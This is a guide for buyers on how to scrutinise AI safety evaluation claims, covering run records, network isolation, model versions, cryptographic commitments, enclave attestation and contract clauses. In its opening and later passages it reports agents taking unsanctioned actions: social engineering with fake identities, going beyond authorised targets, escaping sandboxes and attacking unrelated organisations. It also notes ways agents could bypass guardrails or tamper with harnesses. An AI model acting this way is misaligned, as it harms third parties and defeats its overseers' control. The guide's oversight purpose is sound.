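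Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs, but this rate doesn't measure the chance that the product will attack someone when a customer uses it. AISI says the tested configurations are not commercially available, and most customers don't ask a model to break into a network. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and reused. That agent's behaviour may have led to several of the nine affected runs.

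Another factor was a mistake in the prompt for some runs, which led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because in other runs agents went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed. If the run record includes the prompt version, an investigator can compare how often agents went out of scope with and without the mistake.

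The result is still relevant to the product because it shows that alignment training alone did not reliably prevent social engineering under these conditions. AISI had not told the agents to avoid it because it had not been clear that models with this training needed the instruction. The product's classifiers might have stopped the hacking exercise early, but these runs don't show whether they would have caught the fake identities.

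How much a buyer should worry depends on how it plans to use the model. A company that gives an agent open internet access, login details and a difficult task lasting several days will recreate some of the test's conditions, even with every classifier on. Using the same model to summarise documents, with no tools, will recreate almost none of them.

A test would tell buyers more if it corrected the prompt, stated the limits clearly and ran the model once with the product's classifiers and once without. It should run in a closed copy of the internet services involved. If the unsanctioned actions disappeared only when the classifiers were on, a buyer would know to ask what happens when a classifier fails or the vendor grants an exemption.

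Buyers need to know the safeguard settings for every model in a comparison. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and Astra did so 0% of the time. The sentence reporting these results gives the safeguard setting only for Sol. If Astra had its production safeguards on, they could account for part of the improvement. Buyers also need to know how many attempts the 0% is based on.

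### What reporting guidance asks for

A vendor may say that it follows recognised reporting guidance. Four documents are especially relevant, but they have different purposes and none replaces a full run record.

| Document | Scope | Relevant requests | Network conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, draft of January 2026 | Automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents | Practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results | Addresses sandbox configuration, according to the international network |
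| International network's best practice, July 2026 | Automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities | Model version, provider, settings, safeguards, scoring method and full logs | Recommends disabling internet access where it isn't essential, but doesn't list it as a field to record |
| Network's paper on what evaluators should share, published by ISED | Evaluation reports in general | Purpose, method, model version, settings, prompts, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | Not named |
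| STREAM, version 1, August 2025 | Chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports | Exact model version, active safeguards, number of runs, scoring and uncertainty | Not in its summary checklist |

CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft of NIST AI 800-2 on January 30 and invited comments until March 31. It names procurement specialists among the readers who could benefit. A vendor that claims to follow NIST AI 800-2 should say which version, because the draft describes its practices as preliminary.

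The international network's document has the most detailed advice on settings and logs, but it doesn't cover tests of agents and refers readers elsewhere for sandbox configuration. Hacking scores usually come from tests of agents, so a vendor could follow all of the document's advice and still leave out the conditions that matter most for those scores.

ISED asks for "any other settings that could modulate evaluation results". Internet access fits that description, but an evaluator that doesn't think of it as a setting could leave it out in good faith. The paper also suggests sharing different amounts of detail with the public, trusted organisations and developers. A buyer could reasonably ask for more than the public version under a confidentiality agreement.

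McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give readers the most convenient checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, and say it would be relatively straightforward to extend to cybersecurity. They recommend that developers show an independent third party any details too dangerous to publish, and include that party's statement in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies the checklist to three model reports from spring 2025, giving buyers an example of how to use it.

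STREAM assesses how well an evaluation is reported, not how good the evaluation is, so a developer could disclose everything on the checklist and still have used a poor test. Buyers who rely on any of these documents should also ask for the intended and effective network policies, the number of excluded runs, and the reasons for excluding them.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

The product's name isn't enough to identify the tested model. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received both the final version and what it calls a "railfree" version. A developer may also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. The buyer should ask for the exact version identifier in the run record and compare it with the one the purchased service reports. If the service gives only a general product name, the vendor should state in writing which version it served on a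 given date.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers may serve the same underlying model with "materially different capabilities". Some reduce the numerical precision of the model's calculations to save money (quantisation), or limit how much text the model can process at once. Software errors can also make the model perform worse without stopping it from working. A buyer who uses a cloud reseller therefore needs to know whether the evaluation used that reseller's service or the developer's own.

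The international network advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large differences. Buyers can run a similar check on harmless tasks, using the settings in the run record. They have to compare scores rather than the exact wording of answers, because outputs can vary even at settings meant to minimise randomness.

Suppose the published score is 60%, and the buyer tests the service on *n* similar tasks. If nothing has changed, about 95% of such tests will give a score within this distance of 60%:

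1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*)

- For 25 tasks, this is about 19 percentage points.
- For 100 tasks, it is about 10 points.
- For 400 tasks, it is about 5 points.

A test with 100 tasks can expose a badly degraded service or a much weaker model, but it will often miss a five-point drop. Uncertainty in the published score makes small differences even harder to detect. The buyer can improve the test by using the same tasks as the evaluator and comparing results task by task.

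If the evaluator switched the classifiers off, this approach doesn't work for dangerous capabilities, because the product's classifiers may block the requests. The vendor can instead run the same harmless tasks on the tested configuration and the product, then give the buyer both sets of results. Matching scores would make a mix-up less likely, but wouldn't prove the two models are identical.

### After a model update

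An evaluation result describes the version that was tested, and a later update doesn't make it wrong. How much of the evidence applies to the new version depends on what changed.

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | Evidence to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New training or a new model | Records of the evaluator's methods and sandbox | Capability, behaviour and safeguard results |
| Classifiers or other filters | Capability results measured without them | Results measured with safeguards on |
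| Harness, tools or memory settings | Results from evaluations that used a different, unchanged harness | Results meant to describe the whole product |
| Provider or serving method | Results for the original service | A sample of tasks on the new service |

The third row is easy to overlook because the model hasn't changed. But the ARC-AGI-3 results show that changing how a harness handles memory can raise a score by tens of percentage points. A developer that added such a feature to its product could make an old safety result too optimistic without retraining the model.

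A full evaluation after every small update would be expensive. The vendor can start by running the old and new versions on a fixed sample of earlier tasks under the same conditions. It should report the results for each task as well as the totals. If both versions solve 60 of 100 tasks, the new one may have lost ten abilities and gained ten others, possibly including one in hacking.

The sample should include tasks that the old model failed, since these can reveal a new capability. For a safety claim based on low scores, they are more informative than tasks the old model solved. If the new model solves several of them, the vendor should repeat the full evaluation before citing the old result for the new version.

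A buyer can ask the vendor to put the model version tested and the test date beside every score in its sales material, and to give notice before replacing the model. If the vendor can keep the old version available for a few weeks, the buyer can run its own tasks on both versions before switching.

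## Evidence that can be checked without trusting the vendor

Whoever holds an ordinary log can edit it or leave out entries before a buyer sees it. Several techniques make this harder. The simplest needs only standard software, while others need special hardware or exist only as designs.

### Committing to a log on the day of the run

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. Anyone who runs the function on the same file gets the same fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

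A hash commitment lets a buyer check that a log hasn't changed since the evaluator posted its hash. Suppose an evaluator finishes a run on March 12, computes the SHA-256 hash of the run's egress log, and posts the hash publicly that evening while keeping the log private. In October, a buyer obtains the log and computes its hash. If the whole hash matches the posted one, the log existed in exactly this form on March 12. Changing even one "allowed" to "blocked" would produce a different hash.

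The evaluator should post the fingerprint somewhere it can't edit later, such as a public register or an email to customers. It should also add a random string to the log before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise an outsider could guess likely versions of a short log and test each one. A separate fingerprint for each run lets the evaluator reveal one log without the others.

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the log was complete or accurate. The software may never have recorded the connection, or someone may have deleted the line on March 12 before computing the fingerprint. Committing to the log automatically every few minutes leaves less time for editing, but it doesn't help if the software never recorded the connection. An evaluator could also commit to two versions and later reveal the more flattering one, so each fingerprint needs a run identifier and each run should have only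 one final fingerprint.

### Network taps with committed evidence

One way to deal with missing entries is to have a separate device record the traffic. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes this for a future AI treaty between rival states. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The design works as follows:

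1. A tap on the network cable copies all traffic that crosses the boundary of a group of AI servers. It hashes the traffic in chunks without interpreting the contents.
2. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that splits in two, so the servers' operator and the inspector receive identical copies. The operator recomputes the hashes to check that the tap isn't leaking anything else.
3. The operator stores the traffic and a list of what it says each part contains.
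4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching traffic to isolated computers inside its own facility, which check it against the hashes and rerun the AI model's computation. Only an agreed verdict leaves the facility.

If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the operator fails the check. A rerun that gives a different output is harder to interpret because either a false declaration or a technical fault could cause it, so Cankaya proposes that the two sides investigate.

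Random checks work here because the operator commits to everything before it knows what the inspector will choose to check. Cankaya argues that these checks deter cheating when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks readers to point out mistakes. Its target cost, which is not a measured figure, is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1%. The design relies on guards and inspections to keep traffic from bypassing the tap.

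A commercial buyer rarely needs protection against a hostile state, so a simpler version might be enough. For example, a company independent of the vendor could run the sandbox's only gateway and publish a fingerprint of its log every hour. The vendor then couldn't edit the log or leave out a connection unless the traffic took another route or the two companies colluded.

### How an enclave proves what it loaded

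An enclave, or trusted execution environment, relies on hardware to keep out the computer's operator. It shows outsiders what software it has loaded through a process called remote attestation. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the main steps:

1. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.
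2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software before that layer takes control. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The user sends a random number. The chip signs a report containing this number, the measurements and a new public key for the enclave. The random number shows that the report is fresh.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the software they expected. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical program, the user can calculate the expected measurements independently.
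5. If everything matches, the user encrypts their data so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.

Without public source code, the fourth step shows only that the enclave loaded some fixed program, and the user can't tell what the program does.

The user still has to trust the hardware. Trask and colleagues explain that the guarantees fail if the chip maker and the cloud provider collude, and that the lowest layers of firmware are closed-source. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclaves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. Most buyers need much less security than that, because a vendor that might exaggerate a benchmark score is unlikely to attack its own processors to do so.

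### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for applying attestation to benchmarks when the developer won't share its model and the auditor won't share its questions.

The enclave starts from a public software image and publishes an attestation that includes its encryption key. After checking the attestation, the developer encrypts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and loads them into the enclave. The auditor does the same with the test code and the questions. The enclave hashes the weights, code and questions, runs the test and produces one overall result. It then publishes a signed statement that ties the result to the three hashes.

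A user can later check that the model is the one the auditor tested, as long as the developer also serves it from an enclave. This second enclave hashes its copy of the weights and stops if the hash differs from the published one. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the user's prompt, the model and the audit result. The user checks the signature and looks up the audit in the public log, which gives much stronger evidence than a version name in a system card.

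Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

| Measure | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, uncompressed model, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
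| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of running the model on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. However, that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, each token cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, a hacking run that generated two million tokens would take more than 12 days.

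Most of the delay came from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave made the ordinary processor only about 10% slower. The prototype also had to use the compressed model because memory was limited, and everyone involved had to trust Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so users can choose which signature to trust. But a flaw in any one of the enclaves could then expose the model and the questions.

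The prototype shows that an attested question-and-answer test is possible. It leaves the harder case of a hacking evaluation untested, because none of the three benchmarks let the model act on a network.

### Larger models and a commercial pilot

Enclaves now work with GPUs, which removes most of the speed penalty. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured throughput losses of 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of only 1–3% on newer GPUs with well-chosen settings, but 30–40% with standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, though the 30–40% loss is an unfavorable result for the technology.

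Developers' fear of losing trade secrets is a further obstacle for evaluators who want to look inside a model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, proposes running the model in an enclave, where evaluators would use a standard interface to take measurements from inside the model without seeing its weights. The underlying hardware is ready for use, according to the paper, but the interface has yet to be built and tested.

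Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested part of a similar design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave using eight GPUs. With tools attached to read the model's internal activity, the work took about a third longer in the enclave than outside it, mostly because the tools required a slower operating mode. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company supplied the enclave.

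Both designs control what data leaves the enclave so that evaluators can't take the developer's secrets. These controls are not evidence that an agent under test had no internet access.

The closest thing to a commercial example is a pilot that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. The evaluators couldn't see the weights of Google's Gemini model, and Google couldn't see the test prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a research institute, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, while Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The pilot addresses the risk that a developer might train its model on the test questions, deliberately or by accident.

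It gives buyers less protection against a dishonest developer. Trask and colleagues, who report on the pilot, acknowledge that the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code because some of Google's methods were proprietary. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to check its measurements. Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its own services signed and verified the attestation. The paper reports no scores, and its figure of less than 5% overhead comes from an earlier article by the chip maker NVIDIA. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing costs.

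### What not to infer from an attested safeguard

Attestation can also help a buyer check the safeguard configuration. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a particular guardrail, or safety filter, ran before an agent gave its answer. The enclave measures the guardrail's public code, but not the private agent that the developer loads afterwards. Each answer comes with a signed statement that includes a hash of the question and answer.

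The team tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Running in an enclave made responses and guardrail checks about 25–38% slower, and producing each attestation took another tenth of a second. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one. The verification step detected all 210 of the team's simulated attempts to tamper with the guardrail's code, the attestation or the answer.

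Jin and colleagues warn against treating the attestation as proof of safety. One guardrail they tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a valid attestation could accompany many harmful answers. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can study it and design an agent that gets around it. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave may be able to bypass the guardrail altogether.

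A signed statement that "the misuse classifier was on" does not show how well the classifier works, so a buyer still needs the results of tests against it.

### Does an attestation show that the network was closed?

An attestation identifies the code that the enclave loaded. It is evidence of a closed network only if that code controls the network.

| Where the network rules are | What the attestation shows about isolation |
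|---|---|
| In the measured software | Which rules the enclave loaded |
| In settings loaded after the measurement | Nothing, because the same measurements could accompany any settings |
| In a cloud firewall outside the enclave | Nothing, so the buyer needs the firewall's own records |
| On a separate server that relays traffic | At most, that the enclave sends its traffic to that server |

If Irregular had run its hacking exercises with an attested harness but left network control to an outside firewall, the attestation would have been valid and identical whether the firewall was open or closed. A buyer could not have used it to detect the fault that mattered, an open firewall.

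A sandbox's rules can be inadequate even when an attestation shows them correctly. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the agents escaped through a package service they had permission to use. An attestation could have correctly shown that this service was the only permitted destination, but the buyer would also have needed evidence about the service itself.

In hacking exercises, the model tries to take control of the machines around it, so it may be able to change the network rules if one of those machines enforces them. A better arrangement would put the rules on a separate gateway with its own enclave, where the model has no account and can't run commands. The attestation would have to cover the gateway's rules, and every machine in the exercise would have to send its traffic through the gateway. The gateway could also sign its connection log, so that buyers have evidence of the traffic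 as well as the rules.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could detect a model tampering with its harness or sandbox, because the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the process they describe measures software as it loads, so a model that changed a program already in memory would leave the original measurement unchanged. To detect that change, the enclave would need to keep checking its software during the run, and someone would have to test whether those checks caught a capable attacker.

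If a vendor offers an attestation as proof of isolation, the buyer should ask which measured file contains the network rules and whether anyone could change those rules after the enclave started. If the vendor can't identify the file, the attestation is not evidence of isolation.

### A good proof of a bad test

An enclave runs a test as written, even if the test is badly designed. If the grader accepts an answer that the model copied from a file left in the sandbox, the signed result will count that answer as a success. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of evaluations is at an early stage, so many important properties of a model may remain hard to verify even with secure hardware and proof of the model's identity.

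The vendor can also choose which results to show. In Trask and colleagues' system, whoever hosts the enclave can turn it off. A host that expected a bad score might stop the test before the enclave signed anything and then restart it. Each published attestation would be genuine, but the buyer wouldn't know how many attempts came before it. To prevent this, the vendor could publish a numbered list of planned runs in advance and explain any that didn't finish.

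### Repeating the evaluation

Buyers can avoid many of these problems by repeating the evaluation themselves or having a third party they trust repeat it, because whoever repeats it chooses the sandbox, monitors the network and scores the answers. What an outsider can repeat depends on the kind of test.

| Kind of evaluation | Can a buyer repeat it through the public interface? |
|---|---|
| Public questions, no tools | Yes, with the same prompts, settings and scoring rule |
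| Harmless agent tasks | Yes, if the evaluator releases the harness and the environment |
| Tests of the product's refusals and classifiers | Yes, but only as the product works now |
| Hacking or weapons-related tasks with safeguards removed | No, because the public product keeps its safeguards on |
| Private questions | Only if their owner shares them or runs the test |
| Unreleased or withdrawn models | No |

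The tests a buyer most wants to check are often those run with safeguards removed. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that anyone can test a model through its interface, but developers heavily restrict access to versions without classifiers. Developers have good reason to do this, since attackers could also use a version open to every customer who wanted to check a score.

A third party with special access can repeat these tests. Charnock and colleagues describe two obstacles: the risk of leaking the developer's secrets, and the staff time needed to support outside evaluators. They suggest confidentiality agreements, agreed rules for testing and a dedicated contact at the developer. Enclaves could reduce the risk of leaks, but the developer would still have to agree to the test.

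Even for harmless tasks, an evaluator who sends private questions through the developer's interface reveals them to the developer, which may make them less useful for testing later models. A double-blind evaluation like Google's avoids this.

When a repetition is possible, the buyer should compare the results task by task. Suppose the original evaluation reported 60 successes on 100 tasks and a repetition in a closed sandbox produces 52. If eight tasks changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, the drop is unlikely to be chance. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, the probability of all eight being losses would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. But if 14 tasks changed to failures and six to successes, the drop is still eight points, and a split at least that uneven in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

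Even a clear drop doesn't prove that the model originally copied answers from the internet. The repeat run may have used a weaker harness or a smaller budget, or the developer may have changed the model. The buyer can ask for the original transcripts of the eight tasks and check them for use of outside sources.

Cankaya's design uses a stricter kind of repetition, in which the checking computers rerun the original computation from its recorded inputs and check that the output is the same. A match would be strong evidence that the declared model produced the transcript. But the rerun requires the model's weights and very careful control of the calculations, so a buyer can't do it through a public interface.

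### What vendors offer today

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. The taxonomy, published in September, relies on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 22 and excludes Microsoft's Azure service.

| Evidence | Ansari's rating | What the vendors offered |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation that a model ran in an enclave | Near-term, roughly two to three years | Google and Amazon rented out enclaves, but neither exposed them through its model service |
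| Signed certificate for each output | Needs research, roughly five to ten years | No direct product |
| Zero-knowledge proof, which verifies a computation without revealing the model | Needs research, roughly five to ten years | No product |
| Report of an evaluation's result | Available now | Tools that produced reports, but no cryptographically signed results |

Ansari attributes the lack of attested model services to vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology. The GPU measurements support this, though the difficulties in Google's pilot suggest adapting a proprietary model may take a lot of engineering. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out design principles for running models in enclaves, but Ansari found no such documented service from Anthropic or OpenAI.

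Anthropic and Google cryptographically sign parts of a model's reasoning so that their own systems can detect changes when a customer sends it back. A buyer could mistake these signatures for stronger evidence than they are. Ansari notes that they don't let third parties verify where the content came from. They also don't cover the conditions of an evaluation.

Google's pilot, which took place after Ansari collected the documentation, shows that a developer can run an attested evaluation of a commercial model. But it was a one-off collaboration, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. Evaluators can already use hash commitments, publishing a fingerprint of each run record without special hardware and without revealing anything confidential.

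## How buyers can obtain the evidence

A buyer should start by listing the published results that its decision depends on. A company that wants an agent to restart its servers relies heavily on the claim that the model stays within its instructions, and may not care how well it answers biology questions. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, a guide for government agencies, likewise advises an agency to write down its decision first, including the exact task, the people affected and the uses it will not allow. The buyer doesn't need to spend money checking a result if an error in it wouldn't change the purchase.

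### The request list

The table runs roughly from the cheapest request to the costliest.

| Item | A sufficient answer contains | The vendor may fairly redact | Who should insist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's name and role | The organisation behind each role, its access and its publication terms | Individual testers' names; the evaluator's name until a stated date, while a weakness remains open | Every buyer |
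| Stated network policy | "Closed" or a list of permitted destinations, for each important result | Internal addresses | Every buyer |
| Faults found later | "Affected", "not affected" or "not checked" for each result, with the date of the last check | Names of organisations that a model attacked | Every buyer |
| Model version and safeguards | Exact versions tested and sold; which protections were on | How the classifiers work | Every buyer |
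| Scoring rule and exclusions | Counts of successes, failures, discarded runs and copied answers | Solutions to private tasks | Buyers who choose a model by its score |
| Isolation and escape tests | Date, environment, routes tried, number of serious attempts, all escapes and repairs | Details of weaknesses not yet fixed | Buyers of agents that can run code or reach a network |
| Summary of run records | One row per configuration, with the number of runs and the average score | Confidential prompts and target names | Buyers who give an agent confidential data or login details |
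| Promise to report faults | A signed contract term, with deadlines | Nothing in the term itself | Buyers who give an agent confidential data or login details |
| Network rules and connections | The rules in force in each environment, and one row per destination contacted | Sensitive destinations, replaced with consistent labels | Buyers whose agents can change production systems |
| Log inspection | The original logs and transcripts for runs that the buyer or its representative picks | Passwords and victims' identities | The same buyers, for the results they rely on most |
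| Attestation or an outside repetition | A signed measurement that covers the network rules, or task-by-task results from someone else's sandbox | Model weights and private questions | Governments, operators of critical infrastructure and others who could suffer very large losses |

A small publisher buying a writing assistant that can't run commands or contact other systems can send the first four requests in one email. The vendor needs the same facts to write an accurate system card, so answering shouldn't take long. The publisher has little reason to inspect logs, since an editor will read whatever the assistant writes.

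A payment company that lets an agent change its production systems (the live computers that serve its customers) should ask for everything down to the network rules, and inspect the logs behind one or two crucial results. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) similarly states that the lessons of this year's incidents apply most directly to tools with comparable capabilities and access. A research assistant that reads confidential files and browses the web falls in between. It can't take down a server, but it could send a file to the wrong website, so its buyer should ask for the isolation tests and the summary of run records.

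TAIRC warns agencies not to use proportionality as a reason to drop an entire class of evidence. Even the publisher can get some evidence from the first four rows, covering who ran the test, the network, known faults and the tested version, although most of it will be unsupported statements.

Buyers can also reduce how much evidence they need. If the payment company gives its agent a read-only account and has a person make every change, a misleading score can do much less damage. This may cost less than inspecting logs, and it works even if the vendor never replies.

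### Three terms for evaluation customers

SC Media's October 2026 column proposes three contract terms for organisations that pay for a test.

The first is the run record, which the column compares to the records software teams keep when they release a new version. The evaluator can provide it without revealing anything about other customers.

The second is notice of faults in shared infrastructure. Most incident clauses cover only the customer's own engagement, so a customer would hear if the evaluator leaked the customer's password but might not hear that another customer's test had exposed an open network they both used. The proposed term would require the evaluator to report any material fault in a configuration, harness or shared service that the customer's runs used, whoever discovered it. The notice should give the identifiers and times of the affected runs, the control that failed,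 any outside network activity, the evidence examined so far and the evidence still missing.

The third is the right to have past runs checked for the faulty configuration, which the column calls retrospective mapping. Suppose an evaluator used environment template 14 for twelve customers in March and April, then discovered in May that the template had left a connection open. If it kept good run records, it can search for template 14 and answer all twelve customers the same day. Otherwise, it has to reconstruct the twelve projects from whatever logs remain, perhaps with help from people who never knew which template they were using.

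The third term is of little use without the first, because an evaluator can't check runs it didn't record. The column is a proposal and doesn't name any evaluator that has accepted all three terms.

### Getting the same terms through the developer

A model buyer has no evaluation runs of its own to check and usually no contract with the evaluator, but it can still ask about the published results it relied on. This works only if the developer obtains the information from its evaluators and promises to pass it on. If the buyer purchases access through a cloud company, that company needs the same promise from the developer.

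Federal contractors in the United States already have a similar problem. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that a contractor building on someone else's model may depend on the model's provider for information the contractor has to disclose, and recommends writing disclosure duties into supplier agreements. A developer is well placed to write such duties into its agreements with evaluators because it is their customer. Anthropic, for example, has asked its testing partners to commit to a list of security practices.

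A buyer could propose this clause:

> You will tell us within ten business days if you learn that a material fault may have affected an evaluation result you have published for a model we use. This includes faults in the test environment, network controls, harness, safeguard settings or scoring, no matter who found them or whose test exposed them. You will tell us which results and model versions are involved, what failed, whether any run contacted an outside system, and what you have not yet checked. If we ask, you will check the run records behind those results within 30 days and tell us how many runs used the faulty set-up, how many did not, and how many you cannot classify. You will keep those records for at least twelve months after publication and for as long as you cite the results. You will require the same help from evaluators in all new contracts and request it from evaluators under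 existing contracts. You may withhold victims' names and details that would help an attacker, but you will tell us what kind of information you have withheld.

The words "whoever's test exposed them" matter because the fault in Irregular's environments affected several developers, and one developer might learn of it from another's announcement. The "cannot classify" category stops a vendor from counting runs as unaffected when it has lost their records.

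The developer can meet this clause with little work. A fault in a published result is the same for every customer, so the developer can post one dated correction beside the system card and email the link to every customer whose contract includes the clause. It can also send them all the same run counts.

Buyers of powerful agents may also want remedies, such as the right to suspend the service without paying while the developer investigates, and contract terms on who covers whose losses. ComplexDiscovery notes that the terms between the parties to this year's incidents are not public. It also describes controls such as egress restrictions and monitoring as recognised practice, rather than a settled legal standard for AI evaluations. A buyer who wants a firm duty should therefore put it in the contract.

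US courts can penalise a party for failing to keep relevant records, but only if it had a duty to keep them because it reasonably anticipated litigation. An evaluator that deletes old logs before anyone suspects a fault may not have broken any rule.

A model under test could also attack the buyer's own systems, as Claude did to several organisations unconnected to the tests. The draft clause doesn't cover this because the affected systems may have no connection to a published result. Lowenstein Sandler suggests checking whether agreements with model providers and evaluators require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and reach the company's own, even if the company has no direct relationship with that vendor. A buyer can add a sentence requiring the developer to report promptly any contact a model under test makes with the buyer's systems.

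### Three ways to protect confidential information

Vendors can usually protect legitimate secrets without refusing the whole request. TAIRC suggests confidential annexes, controlled testing environments, independent assessors and narrow audit rights. It argues that calling information proprietary should affect how the vendor discloses it but should not end the inquiry.

In an inspection under a non-disclosure agreement, the buyer's engineer reads the original records, perhaps on the vendor's computer and without taking copies. The engineer can follow up a strange connection immediately, which makes this the best route for a buyer with the right staff. Inspection is slow, however, and the buyer can't share the findings with other customers. The agreement should allow the engineer to report a conclusion to the buyer's managers, insurers and regulators. The vendor should supply the complete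 list of runs before the engineer chooses which ones to inspect, so that the vendor can't prepare only those.

An independent reader sees the confidential records and writes a summary for one or more buyers. Anthropic has proposed a similar arrangement for the AI industry. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes a framework in which an outside evaluator would receive unredacted risk reports and system cards. The evaluator would publish a review of the risk report, including whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate and material. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its criticisms.

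That proposal concerns risk reports, but a reader could judge redactions in network logs in the same way. Buyers should agree on the questions beforehand and help choose the reader, especially if the vendor pays. The summary should give the number of runs examined and list anything the reader asked for but did not receive. A sentence such as "we found no significant concerns" is not enough, since the reader may have looked at only ten runs.

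Redacted logs are easy to share, and buyers can analyse them with their own tools. However, buyers can't tell whether the vendor redacted a password or an embarrassing connection. Having an independent reader check the redacted entries solves much of this problem. If a vendor redacts 300 of a log's 10,000 entries, the reader can check all 300 while the buyers analyse the other 9,700.

For most buyers, the reader's summary is the most practical option because they can understand it without a network engineer and the vendor has to open its records only once.

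### Comparison with ordinary software assurance

Software buyers already accept evidence they can't fully inspect, such as SOC 2 reports. For these reports, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls over security and related matters. A Type II report covers how well the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Vendors usually share it under a non-disclosure agreement.

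A SOC 2 report may not cover AI evaluations, because the vendor chooses which systems are in scope and the report can leave out controls run by a subcontractor, such as an outside evaluator. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to obtain SOC 2 Type II reports, where available, along with reports on two ISO management standards. Its scope check covers training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure but doesn't mention evaluation environments, so a developer could pass it even if its evaluations ran in an open sandbox at another company.

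Even a report that includes the evaluation environment might show only that engineers usually followed the procedure for changing firewall rules. The accountant normally tests a sample of changes, and the sample may not include a change that left a sandbox open. A buyer can use the report as evidence of the vendor's general competence, but still needs the records for the result it relies on.

Penetration-test letters are another common form of evidence. In these letters, a security firm confirms that it tried to break into a product on certain dates, and may add that the vendor fixed the serious weaknesses. They are a useful model for confidentiality because they can give the scope and outcome of a test without describing how to attack the product. But a penetration tester can usually test the same product again, whereas evaluators often delete a sandbox when a run ends. A letter written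 months later can't confirm that the sandbox was closed unless someone tested it or kept records at the time.

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, comes closest to what buyers need from evaluators. It requires a laboratory to keep records detailed enough to repeat the work under similar conditions. If the laboratory finds that its work didn't meet requirements, it must notify the customer where necessary. These rules resemble SC Media's run record and fault notice, but the customer is whoever ordered the test, usually the developer.

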